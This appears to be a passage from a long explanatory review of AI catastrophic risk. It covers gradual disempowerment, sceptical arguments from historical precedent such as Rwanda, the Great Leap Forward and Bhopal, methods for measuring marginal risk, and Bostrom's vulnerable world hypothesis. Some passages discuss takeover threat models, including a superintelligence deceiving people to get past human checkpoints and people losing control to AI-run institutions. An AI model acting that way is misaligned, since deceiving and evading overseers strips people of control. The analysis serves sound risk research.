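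In the mild form of this outcome, people would be rich and comfortable but have little say over the future. In the severe form, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people could not afford necessities and might even die out. The severe form requires much more to go wrong, including governments failing to protect people's basic needs.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Airline passengers, for example, cannot fly the aircraft but still choose where to go. They keep that control only while they can change airlines. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say that delegation does not disempower people as long as they can revise the arrangement or replace the system.

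There is little direct evidence on whether separate harms could add up to a catastrophe. Sharma and colleagues suggest an early stage in which people keep their jobs but present an AI's judgments as their own, and these teams outcompete people who work without AI. Their data on conversations with Claude show that some individuals do defer in this way, but not whether humans are losing influence over institutions.

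### What the models leave out

Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, and compares the exercise to NASA listing the ways a space mission could fail. This is a reasonable way to decide what to study, but it isn't enough to decide how much a government should spend on prevention, or whether to give up the benefits of AI to avoid the danger.

Bales also deliberately leaves out benefits and defences, arguing that they will matter less in the worst scenarios. But the likelihood of those scenarios depends partly on how well the defences work. AI can help to secure computers as well as attack them, and may make governments more capable. Harms can also offset one another. In Bales's example, a dramatic accident leads to stricter rules, which prevent other harms. A model that leaves out these effects can show how things might go wrong, but not whether AI makes society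 more fragile on balance.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related objection that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that slows the process down. People who lose work or status tend to organise. For example, English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. Countries also have different laws and institutions, so they are unlikely to all hand over power in the same way.

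Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some of this, replying that companies profiting from AI will use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that automated police could stop protests before they grow. The history of resistance is also mixed. The machine-breakers lost, while the writers had a strong union and employers who still needed them, an advantage that AI might remove. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, since past societies' escapes from technological traps do not guarantee another. A backlash could also turn violent, replacing a slow loss of influence with a different disaster.

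None of the models shows when the damage would become irreversible. Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds to later work, and Kulveit and colleagues list them as an open research question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice a gradual loss of control until they have already given up their authority. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes that institutions treat human judgment as a harmful delay and delegate more, so people lose their skills until nobody can challenge the system. However, the evidence that people lose skills by using AI is mixed, and people can relearn skills if somebody still knows how to teach them.

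### What would count as evidence

The models predict different things, so researchers could look for signs of each separately.

| Model | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Polycrisis | Towns that lost many jobs to AI take longer than similar towns to recover from an unrelated cyberattack | Harms do no more damage together than apart, or one harm prompts rules that reduce the others |
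| Accumulative hypothesis | Recovery takes longer after each shock of similar size | Shocks become more frequent, but recovery stays as fast or gets faster |
| Gradual disempowerment | Workers' share of income falls, and governments respond less to voters as it does | Governments remain responsive even where AI does much of the work, and institutions regularly take tasks back from AI |

A fall in workers' share of income would by itself be weak evidence for the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because by some measures the share of American income that goes to employees has drifted down since about 1970, long before modern AI. A further fall would be much stronger evidence if it were steepest in the industries that use the most AI and if voters were losing influence at the same time.

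Institutions could also test directly whether they can still reverse a decision to delegate work to AI. A tax office that uses AI to assess returns could have its staff do the work unaided for a month each year. If they couldn't manage it even slowly, the director would have the legal power to switch the system off but couldn't do so in practice.

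## The argument that humans cause catastrophes without AI

Criminals can shut down a hospital without AI, and governments mishandled emergencies long before anyone built a chatbot. The argument from precedent starts from facts like these and concludes that AI calls for no special alarm, because humans have caused comparable catastrophes without it. A careful sceptic would put it like this:

1. Humans have killed millions of people with rifles, machetes and bad farming policy.
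2. They could do so because those in power wanted it or ignored it, and nobody was able to stop them.
3. Better institutions would reduce that danger, whatever tools people have.
4. People have often predicted disaster from a new technology and been wrong.
5. So unless somebody shows that AI makes catastrophes much likelier or much larger, governments should improve their institutions and treat AI like other technologies.

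Put this way, the argument places the burden of proof on those who want special measures, without assuming that AI is harmless. Placing the burden there is reasonable because such measures cost money and restrict people who have done nothing wrong.

### Four separate claims

In everyday debate the argument is usually looser, and people who make it tend to run four claims together:

- AI is not necessary for a catastrophe.
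- Humans are the real cause of catastrophes.
- The past frequency of catastrophes is the best guide to future risk.
- AI deserves no special alarm.

Catastrophes can happen without AI, as famines have. But this is little evidence of how much AI might add to the risk. People who have never smoked can get lung cancer, for example, yet smoking causes most cases.

The claim that humans are the real cause needs separate support, because an event can have several causes. An arsonist who uses petrol is to blame for the fire, but the house might have survived if he had only had matches. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar claim, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. It holds that AI can threaten humanity's survival only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, greed or ignorance, so society can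 deal with the threat by dealing with those failings.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that a human failing is always to blame. Researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender of the argument can reply that a lack of coordination is a human failing too. But if every harm from technology counts as a human failing, the claim becomes trivially true and gives no guidance on what to do.

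Relying on how often catastrophes happened in the past fits badly with the claim that humans are the real cause. If people do as much harm as their tools allow, catastrophes should become more or less frequent when the tools change.

Someone could accept all three of these claims and still be alarmed about AI, so the sceptic must also show that AI adds little risk. A violent history can even make AI more worrying. If the yearly chance of a war that kills ten million people is 1 per cent without AI, and AI raises it by half, AI adds 0.5 percentage points. If humans were more peaceful and the chance were only 0.1 per cent, the same proportional increase would add 0.05 points.

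### Four disasters that people were in a position to prevent

The historian Gerhard Weinberg put the death toll of the Second World War at about 60 million. Other estimates run from 50 to 85 million, depending mainly on how many deaths from famine and disease they include. Germany had a parliament that could have restrained Hitler, but in March 1933, with communist deputies under arrest or in hiding and stormtroopers in the building, it voted to let his government make laws without it. General Ludwig Beck, the army's chief of staff, resigned in August 1938 over the plan to attack Czechoslovakia, but the other senior generals stayed at their posts. The League of Nations could condemn aggression but had no army to stop it.

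Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to rapidly industrialise China and collectivise its farms. The famine that followed killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961. In the 1980s, demographers working from official population statistics mostly estimated 23 to 30 million deaths. The journalist Yang Jisheng later estimated 36 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter at least 45 million.

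During the Great Leap Forward, China had plenty of officials to supervise the harvest, but many reported far more grain than there was because those who told the truth risked punishment. The state then took its share of the reported harvest. If a village grew 100 tonnes, reported 200 and owed 30 per cent, it had to hand over 60 tonnes and had 40 left to eat. An honest report would have left it 70. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in July 1959, before the worst year of the famine, and Mao dismissed him.

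In Rwanda, extremists from the Hutu majority murdered most of the country's Tutsi minority in about 100 days from April 1994. In a 1999 report for Human Rights Watch, Alison Des Forges estimated that at least 500,000 people died, while the Rwandan government has counted over a million. That is 5,000 to 10,000 people a day, and the killers had mostly simple weapons. The economist Philip Verwimp examined records of nearly 60,000 victims in the western region of Kibuye and found that roughly half had died by machete and about one in seven by firearm.

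The United Nations had some 2,500 peacekeepers in Rwanda. Their commander, Roméo Dallaire, learned of hidden weapons in January and proposed to seize them, but UN headquarters forbade it. After soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers on 7 April, Belgium withdrew its troops and the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270. The governor of Butare kept his region fairly calm for nearly two weeks, until the government removed him. The massacres then began there, and the killers later murdered him too.

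The Bhopal disaster was an industrial accident on a much smaller scale. On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of a toxic chemical escaped from a pesticide plant in the Indian city. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The Indian government has counted 5,295 deaths. Amnesty International estimates more than 22,000, including people who died of their injuries in later years. Union Carbide's inspectors had reported serious hazards at the plant in 1982. By the night of the leak, managers had turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, and workers had disconnected the flare meant to burn off escaping gas. Operators noticed a leak about an hour before the disaster but put off dealing with it until after a tea break. Union Carbide has always blamed sabotage for the leak.

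These cases support the sceptics' main point that several kinds of human failure can cause disaster without AI. In Rwanda, people with machetes killed faster than many modern armies have. But the political scientist Scott Straus estimates that about 200,000 people took part in the Rwandan killings, an average of only a few victims each. Mao, too, relied on officials in every village. These precedents show what a government can do when it mobilises a large part of its population. They are much weaker evidence about what a small group could do with better tools, or what a ruler could do with machines in place of the villagers and soldiers. The best precedent for a small group is probably Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to commit mass murder but mostly failed.

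### Is war dying out?

Whether past frequency is reassuring depends partly on whether wars are becoming rarer or less deadly. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence of nearly every kind had declined over the centuries. The great powers had not fought one another directly since the Korean War, and annual battle deaths per 100,000 people had fallen from more than 20 around 1950 to less than one in the early 2000s. Pinker also adjusted the death tolls of older wars for the smaller populations of their time, which moved the Second World War from first to ninth among history's worst atrocities. An eighth-century Chinese rebellion topped the adjusted list, but its supposed toll of 36 million comes from a fall in census figures that may have occurred mostly because the state had stopped counting people.

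Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who study the statistics of extreme events, replied that seventy quiet years prove very little. They examined about two thousand years of wars and estimated that those killing at least ten million people are on average more than a century apart, though the gaps vary widely, so a gap of seventy years is not unusual.

However, a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. In a 2018 analysis of 95 wars between states since 1823, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset found that, among the larger wars, one ten times as deadly is only about 70 per cent less likely. The following table applies that pattern to 1,000 imaginary wars that each kill at least 10,000 people. To keep the sums simple, each war kills the minimum for its row.

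| Deaths in the war | Number of wars | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 700 | 7 million |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 210 | 21 million |
| 1 million to 10 million | 63 | 63 million |
| 10 million or more | 27 | 270 million |

The 27 largest wars cause three-quarters of the deaths. A historian who had seen only 30 wars from this world would have a 44 per cent chance of missing all 27, and in that case would think war far less deadly than it is. For the same reason, Clauset calculated that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could confidently call it a trend.

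In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found that wars had started less often since the end of the Cold War, but saw no sign over two centuries that wars had become less deadly once they started. Pinker replied to his statistical critics that he had never called a great war impossible or expected the decline to continue by itself. His case also rests on causes such as trade and democracy, which counting wars doesn't test. But in 2022, fighting in Ethiopia and Ukraine drove deaths from organised violence to their highest level since 1994, according to researchers at Uppsala University.

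On balance, this dispute weakens the argument from precedent. If Pinker is right, something changed the frequency of war, so past frequency was a poor guide to the decades that followed. If his critics are right, the record is too short to show how often the largest catastrophes happen.

### Should estimates start from zero?

Some sceptics apply the same method to human extinction. The forum post *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that forecasters should begin with the base rate, meaning how often something has happened before. Humans have never gone extinct, so the post argues that estimates of the threat from technology should start from a base rate of zero, although it grants that the past is a limited guide.

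How much a quiet record tells us depends on its length. If a disaster has the same chance *p* of happening every year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of such a run is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, which puts an upper limit of roughly 1 in 100,000 on the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, which puts an upper limit of 3.6 per cent on the yearly chance of nuclear use. For an AI catastrophe, the four years since the release of ChatGPT give an upper limit of 53 per cent, which is too high to be reassuring. The true figures could be far lower. But a forecaster who starts from zero for AI is treating a technology that is a few years old as if it had the long record of asteroids and volcanoes.

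The early history of nuclear weapons shows how precedent can mislead. In March 1945 ordinary incendiary bombs killed some 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night, about as many as the atomic bomb killed in Hiroshima that August. A sceptic could have cited this at the time to play down the new weapon, but within nine years the United States had tested a bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

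People have also overestimated the danger of a weapon. In 1937 British planners expected German bombers to kill 600,000 people in the first two months of a war, but bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in six years. Precedent was a bad guide to the other weapon, but it would have been a better guide to bombing than the experts were. To know whether to rely on precedent, people had to study what each weapon could do.

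### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case against special alarm about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that a new ability does good or harm only once people use it. Companies need time to build products and reorganise their work, and this delay gives society many chances to intervene.

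Narayanan and Kapoor take several dangers seriously, including inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy. They argue that people and organisations cause these harms by using AI for their own ends, with the technology "merely serving as an amplifier" of society's existing weaknesses. They expect such harms to be serious but probably not existential. They also argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about such weapons is already online and defences such as restricting dangerous materials work against any attacker. The trial with 153 novices, in which AI made no significant difference, fits this view, but it tested models from mid-2025. Also, if AI increases the number of attackers, more of them will get past a defence that stops nine in ten.

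Calling AI "merely" an amplifier may also understate the danger, because an amplifier can turn a small disturbance into a large one. Opinio Juris described the danger of AI in choosing military targets this way. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret abilities and needs separate study, so their conclusions do not cover targeting systems like the one the US military used in Iran, or nuclear warning.

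Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents because they have records of many similar ones, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no useful set of similar events for AI risk. In their view, estimates of its probability are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. This counts equally against confident predictions of doom and the advice to start from a probability of zero.

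Narayanan and Kapoor do find evidence in history that regulation can work. Companies in meatpacking, mining and aviation once competed by cutting corners on safety, until rules made them bear the cost. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has outlasted two riskier rivals, one of which lost its licence. They accept that social media went less well, partly because a social harm is much harder to trace to an algorithm than a crash is to a car. Hidden influence on a minister would be at least as hard to trace.

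Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if the technology improves quickly. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of their argument about the economy but not about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he concluded that AI's risks make it an exception to normal technology.

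Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Protection depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the technology. They expect a rough transition in which schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

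They still oppose what they call extraordinary intervention. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what others might do with their products, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. They warn that such measures tend to grow. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software to keep it from criminals, and later had to relax the rules. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping. They also argue that because open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, limiting access achieves little unless governments use the delay to strengthen their defences.

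In July 2026, Narayanan added in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct unless and until there is a break with the past, for instance if AI systems begin to improve themselves. That qualification is sensible, but it means the argument cannot rule out such a break.

### Checkpoints and limited attention

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 article in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, argues instead that a rogue superintelligence is very unlikely to wipe out humanity. Such a system would need people to run its power stations and make its chips. Before it could do without them, society would have to automate the whole economy or give machines control of terrible weapons. Each of these steps is a "checkpoint" at which people could stop.

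They also argue that attention is limited. Legislators pass only so many laws a year, and time spent on extinction can't be spent on surveillance or disinformation. They point out that society spends little on deflecting asteroids, even though one could kill everyone, because other problems are more pressing.

Swoboda and colleagues reply to both points in their published critique. They argue that a superintelligence able to persuade and deceive people might get past the later checkpoints, so the early ones matter most. They also find little evidence that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. For example, California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. This covers one state over a short period, so it shows only that legislators can attend to both kinds of risk.

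Bhopal suggests another weakness, which is that people may not use checkpoints to prevent harm unless they are supervised effectively. The plant had several checkpoints, but people had disabled some and ignored others.

Richards and colleagues reject making extinction by a rogue AI a global priority, but they do not think AI under human direction is safe. They call mass death from the misuse of ordinary AI "a real possibility". They also suggest that flawed AI in a nuclear weapons system could accidentally kill millions, and that a stupid system is more likely to do this than a brilliant one.

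### Michael Huemer on the human threat

The philosopher Michael Huemer makes the same distinction more sharply in his blog essay *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* He gives several reasons to doubt that AI will turn on humanity. Researchers have a long history of exaggerated predictions, such as the 1958 claim that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. People are also biased towards predicting disaster. Huemer thinks that present systems have no desires, and that a machine without desires would be extremely unlikely to stumble on the long series of actions needed to kill everyone.

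Huemer argues that even a brilliant machine with bad aims could be contained, because intelligence does not cancel a large disadvantage. For example, he says the world's best chess program would always lose to the champion Magnus Carlsen if it started without a knight. This example is now weaker, because a program trained to play without a knight has beaten grandmasters in fast games. But his general point still has some force, because intelligence alone is not enough to get out of a locked cell.

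Huemer then turns to what he considers the biggest threat to human survival, which is other humans:

1. A very small number of people would kill everyone, or everyone of a certain kind, if they could.
2. So far the weapons that come closest, nuclear ones, have been expensive and difficult to make.
3. If a technology that could destroy humanity became cheap and widely available, one of those people would use it.

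This argument is strong because the world has so many people. If only one person in a billion would use a technology that made mass killing easy, that is still about eight people. Huemer also notes that nobody has seen a murderous superintelligence, whereas history proves that murderous humans exist. He concludes that AI safety features are not enough, because society must also stop people from deliberately disabling them. People can already disable them in open-weight models. The argument's weak point is that it assumes AI will make mass killing easy without showing that it ever will.

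Huemer is as convinced as any sceptic that humans are the real danger, which is why he worries about what technology might enable them to do. Finding rogue AI far-fetched is therefore not a reason to be calm about AI. Doubts about rogue AI concern whether a machine would have bad aims, but a human attacker could use AI to pursue his own.

### If people are the problem, why trust their supervision?

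The most direct reply to the argument from precedent is that, in its own examples, people often caused catastrophes or failed to stop them. Generals, party officials, peacekeepers and plant managers were all in a position to object to the disasters described above, and some did. Having a person in charge of an AI system is therefore weak reassurance, and a sceptic who cites these disasters cannot easily argue that AI is safe because humans control it.

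The list of failures behind this reply does not show how often supervision fails, because historians write far more about disasters than about the times somebody prevented one. Thousands of chemical plants ran safely on the night of the Bhopal leak, for example. The reply gives a reason to be less reassured by human supervision, but it does not show whether AI increases the danger.

Sceptics can answer that this argument points to the wrong remedy. If weak institutions cause disasters, governments should strengthen them, and fear of a particular technology is a distraction. The history of famine offers good evidence that institutions matter. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because newspapers report hunger and voters punish governments that ignore it. China had neither democracy nor a free press during its famine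 in 1959. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) give similar advice about AI. They reviewed 81 academic papers on its existential risks and found that few considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. They urge researchers to look less at the worst imaginable outcome and more at how societies build AI into their institutions.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing familiar human failings would reduce many serious risks from AI. But they argue that AI disasters still need specific study, because it may be necessary for learning which failings matter. A bank regulator and a DNA supplier, for example, need to guard against different mistakes. Good institutions are also often built around a particular technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material, and governments still consider its work necessary even though people also kill with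 machetes. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to uranium, which inspectors can track.

Some measures are useful whichever side of this disagreement is right. Suppliers who screen orders for dangerous DNA protect people whether or not an attacker uses AI, and hospitals that can operate without their computers can keep working through a cyberattack of either kind. Other measures, such as a law on whose orders a robot soldier must obey, make sense only if AI creates new dangers.

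The larger problem for the sceptics is that the safeguards they favour may take too long to put in place. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking they recommend, which requires many agencies to cooperate and legislators to fund it. Air travel took several decades to become very safe, as investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules. But in cyber capabilities, open-weight models have recently been about half a year behind the best closed ones.

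## Measuring what AI adds to the danger

Slow safeguards may be good enough if AI adds little to the danger, but not if it adds a great deal. Both sides therefore need an estimate of marginal risk, which is the risk with AI minus the risk without it. History can help a sceptic estimate the risk without AI, but it cannot show that AI adds nothing. A frightening scenario doesn't prove that AI adds risk, since the same disaster might have happened without AI.

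### Attempts, chances and harm

For deliberate attacks, the harm to expect over a period is the product of three quantities:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm done by a success

AI could increase all three. It might encourage people who would otherwise have given up at the planning stage, help them avoid mistakes, or let them attack a thousand hospitals instead of one. It could also reduce all three, for instance by helping police find plotters, suppliers spot suspicious orders and scientists design vaccines. The same calculation applies to accidents if "attempts" means occasions when somebody could make the mistake, such as each time an army's staff approve a target in a given day.

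Each quantity needs its own evidence. The biology trial with 153 novices measured part of an attacker's chance of success, but it could not show whether AI makes more people try. Counting attempts is also hard, because an attacker who uses AI might otherwise have used another method. For example, AI has probably saved lives if a man drops a plan to plant a bomb and instead spends two years failing to grow a virus with a chatbot's help.

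An invented example shows how the quantities combine. Suppose that without AI, ten groups in a decade try to kill a million people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of success. The expected number of catastrophes is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for rare and independent events, gives the chance of at least one as 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 per cent. Now suppose AI doubles the number of attempts and triples each group's chance of success, but also improves defence:

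| | Attempts | Chance each succeeds | Expected catastrophes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| With AI, no better defence | 20 | 3% | 0.6 | 45% |
| With AI, defence halves the danger | 20 | 1.5% | 0.3 | 26% |
| With AI, defence cuts it by 90% | 20 | 0.3% | 0.06 | 5.8% |

If defence halves the danger, AI adds about 16 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If defence cuts the danger by 90 per cent, a catastrophe is less likely with AI than without it, even though AI helps attackers just as much. AI leaves the chance unchanged when defence stops five in six of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Measuring only how much AI helps attackers therefore can't show whether AI makes a catastrophe more likely.

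A defence counts in AI's favour only if AI made it possible. If governments would have halved the danger anyway, the expected number without AI is 0.05 rather than 0.1, and AI's contribution to the danger looks larger. The size of the harm matters too. Suppose AI also raised the death toll of a successful attack from one million to five million. In the case where defence halves the danger, expected deaths would rise fifteenfold, from 100,000 without AI to 1.5 million with it, while the chance of a catastrophe would less than triple.

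Percentages can mislead when measuring the risk AI adds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating this marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method that later work on AI policy often cites. They wanted to know how much open-weight models add to the risk of misuse, compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. Their method has six steps, which they applied to software that automatically finds security flaws:

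| Step | What they found for software flaws in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat and who would carry it out | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit |
| Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one flaw |
| Describe the existing defences | Companies use several layers of protection and pay people who report flaws |
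| Look for evidence of added risk | They knew of no attacker who had succeeded in automating the search with open models |
| Judge how easily people can defend against the added risk | Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws |
| State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and invest in using them |

They concluded that open models added little risk of this kind at the time. But they found that open models had already done clear harm through fake sexual images of real people, which were difficult to defend against. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. Those six could still be right, but they had not shown on their own that open models raised the risk.

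The conclusion about software is now out of date. An open-weight model has since used Firefox's published fixes to build working attacks on the browser, and defenders' head start with the best models lasts only about half a year. The steps are still useful because they show which parts of the old conclusion have to change.

The idea spread quickly, and the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of greater openness by marginal risk. OpenAI assessed the marginal risk of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Other open-weight models did about as well, but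 OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b could add new biological capabilities.

Other researchers try to quantify the whole chain of events. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each step of a scenario without AI, using past frequencies, incident reports and expert judgment, and then estimates how AI changes it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to crimes such as phishing and the extortion of small companies, which happen often enough to provide data. There are no past cases of an engineered pandemic, so the estimate without AI is mostly judgment.

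*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools. For example, a test might show that a model answers dangerous questions correctly, but not whether a search engine would have provided the same information.

### When every increase looks small

A marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. AI companies' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

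Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a large increase in risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each new model raises the expected number of catastrophes per decade by 5 per cent, starting from 0.1. After twenty releases the expected number is about 0.27 (0.1 × 1.05²⁰), and the chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade has risen from 9.5 to 23 per cent. Yet no single release adds more than 0.013 to the expected number, so a company could truthfully report a small marginal risk for every release.

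Bengio and colleagues give the same warning about successive open-weight releases. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that a company can make any increase look acceptable by splitting it into smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1 per cent a month together add 10 per cent a month. One reader's calculation shows that marginal risk can be small even when total risk is high. Suppose several developers are each 80 per cent likely to build an AI capable of killing everyone, the first to do so decides the outcome, and there is a 10 per cent chance that its system is safe. With two developers, the chance of doom is 86.4 per cent. A third adds only 2.9 points, so it could call its contribution small even though the total is now 89.3 per cent.

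Companies have an incentive to choose a convenient baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six companies had safety policies that referred, explicitly or by implication, to the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It could do so only if the total risk did not meaningfully rise, and it had to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

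The reasoning is partly sound, because safeguarding one model achieves little if attackers can use a competitor's unprotected model instead. But Williams and colleagues point out that it holds only if attackers already know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using the two together. It fails for many accidents, because a second careless company exposes more users to harm. Companies might also each behave recklessly because they expect the others to.

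Older industries also set absolute limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. A limit on the total risk from AI would stop many small increases from adding up unnoticed. But to enforce it, regulators would have to estimate that total, which is harder than comparing two models because catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them.

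### What a clean record shows

Neither AI nor terrorists using it have yet caused a global catastrophe. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse of open-weight models as evidence of safety. It is some evidence, but very little, because four years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT's release are compatible with a yearly chance of one of up to about 53 per cent.

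Four years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. In the invented example, the expected number of catastrophes was 0.1 per decade without AI and 0.3 with AI and moderate defences. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 96 per cent at the lower rate and 89 per cent at the higher one. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should be 52 per cent sure of the lower one after those four years. They would need about 147 such years in total to become 95 per cent sure.

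These calculations also assume that the danger stays constant, which new capabilities make implausible. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent in the first year and doubles every year after that. There would still be an 86 per cent chance of getting through the first four years without one. That record would look more reassuring each year, even though the chance of a catastrophe would be rising, reaching 16 per cent in the fifth year.

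Researchers can learn more from events that happen often. Repeated tests show whether models are improving at a dangerous task, and near misses show which safeguards fail. Changes in test results or near misses can appear years before a catastrophe, though neither directly measures the chance of one.

Human extinction poses a further difficulty, because nobody would be left to observe a record that included it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2019) compares two calculations by American weapons scientists. Before the first atomic test in 1945, they calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. Before a hydrogen bomb test in 1954, they predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had misjudged one of its ingredients. People survived the 1954 mistake and could study it, but nobody would have been left to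 report a mistake in the 1945 calculation.

This effect, known as observation selection, makes survival hard to interpret. Imagine 200 planets with civilisations like ours. On 100 of them the technology is safe and every civilisation survives, and on the other 100 it destroys 90 of the civilisations. The 110 survivors, on both kinds of planet, all see a record without extinction. A survivor might still reason that the technology is safe for 100 of the 110, so it is probably safe for them too. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning is valid when there is only one planet to consider.

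The effect is strongest for extinction and much weaker for disasters that leave most people alive. If a war had killed 10 per cent of humanity in 1962, billions of people today would know about it. Asteroid craters and the fossils of other species also help scientists estimate natural dangers without relying only on human survival, but there is no comparable record of other civilisations that built advanced AI.

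### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom mainly argues that precedent could fail suddenly. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Because people cannot un-invent things, a single black ball would be enough to destroy civilisation.

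Bostrom's main illustration begins in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough. In his scenario, governments could have banned nuclear physics, but other scientists would have rediscovered the secret and some would have revealed it. Governments could also have confiscated glass and batteries, but not all of them. Among the millions of people able to destroy a city, some would have done so out of hatred or delusion, for money, or just to see what would happen.

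The day before that discovery, a forecaster would have correctly found no case in which an individual had destroyed a city, but that record would have been completely misleading about future risk. The discovery would have sharply raised two terms in the sum above at the same time, the harm from one success and the chance of success.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes in secret, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, about 1.2 billion people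 today, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade.

A weapon that is fairly hard to make can still threaten civilisation if it does enough harm. If five semi-skilled people could make a small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. But if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. AI could help bring this about by helping scientists discover such a pathogen or by reducing the skill needed to make it. A cheap enough defence, however, could remove the vulnerability.

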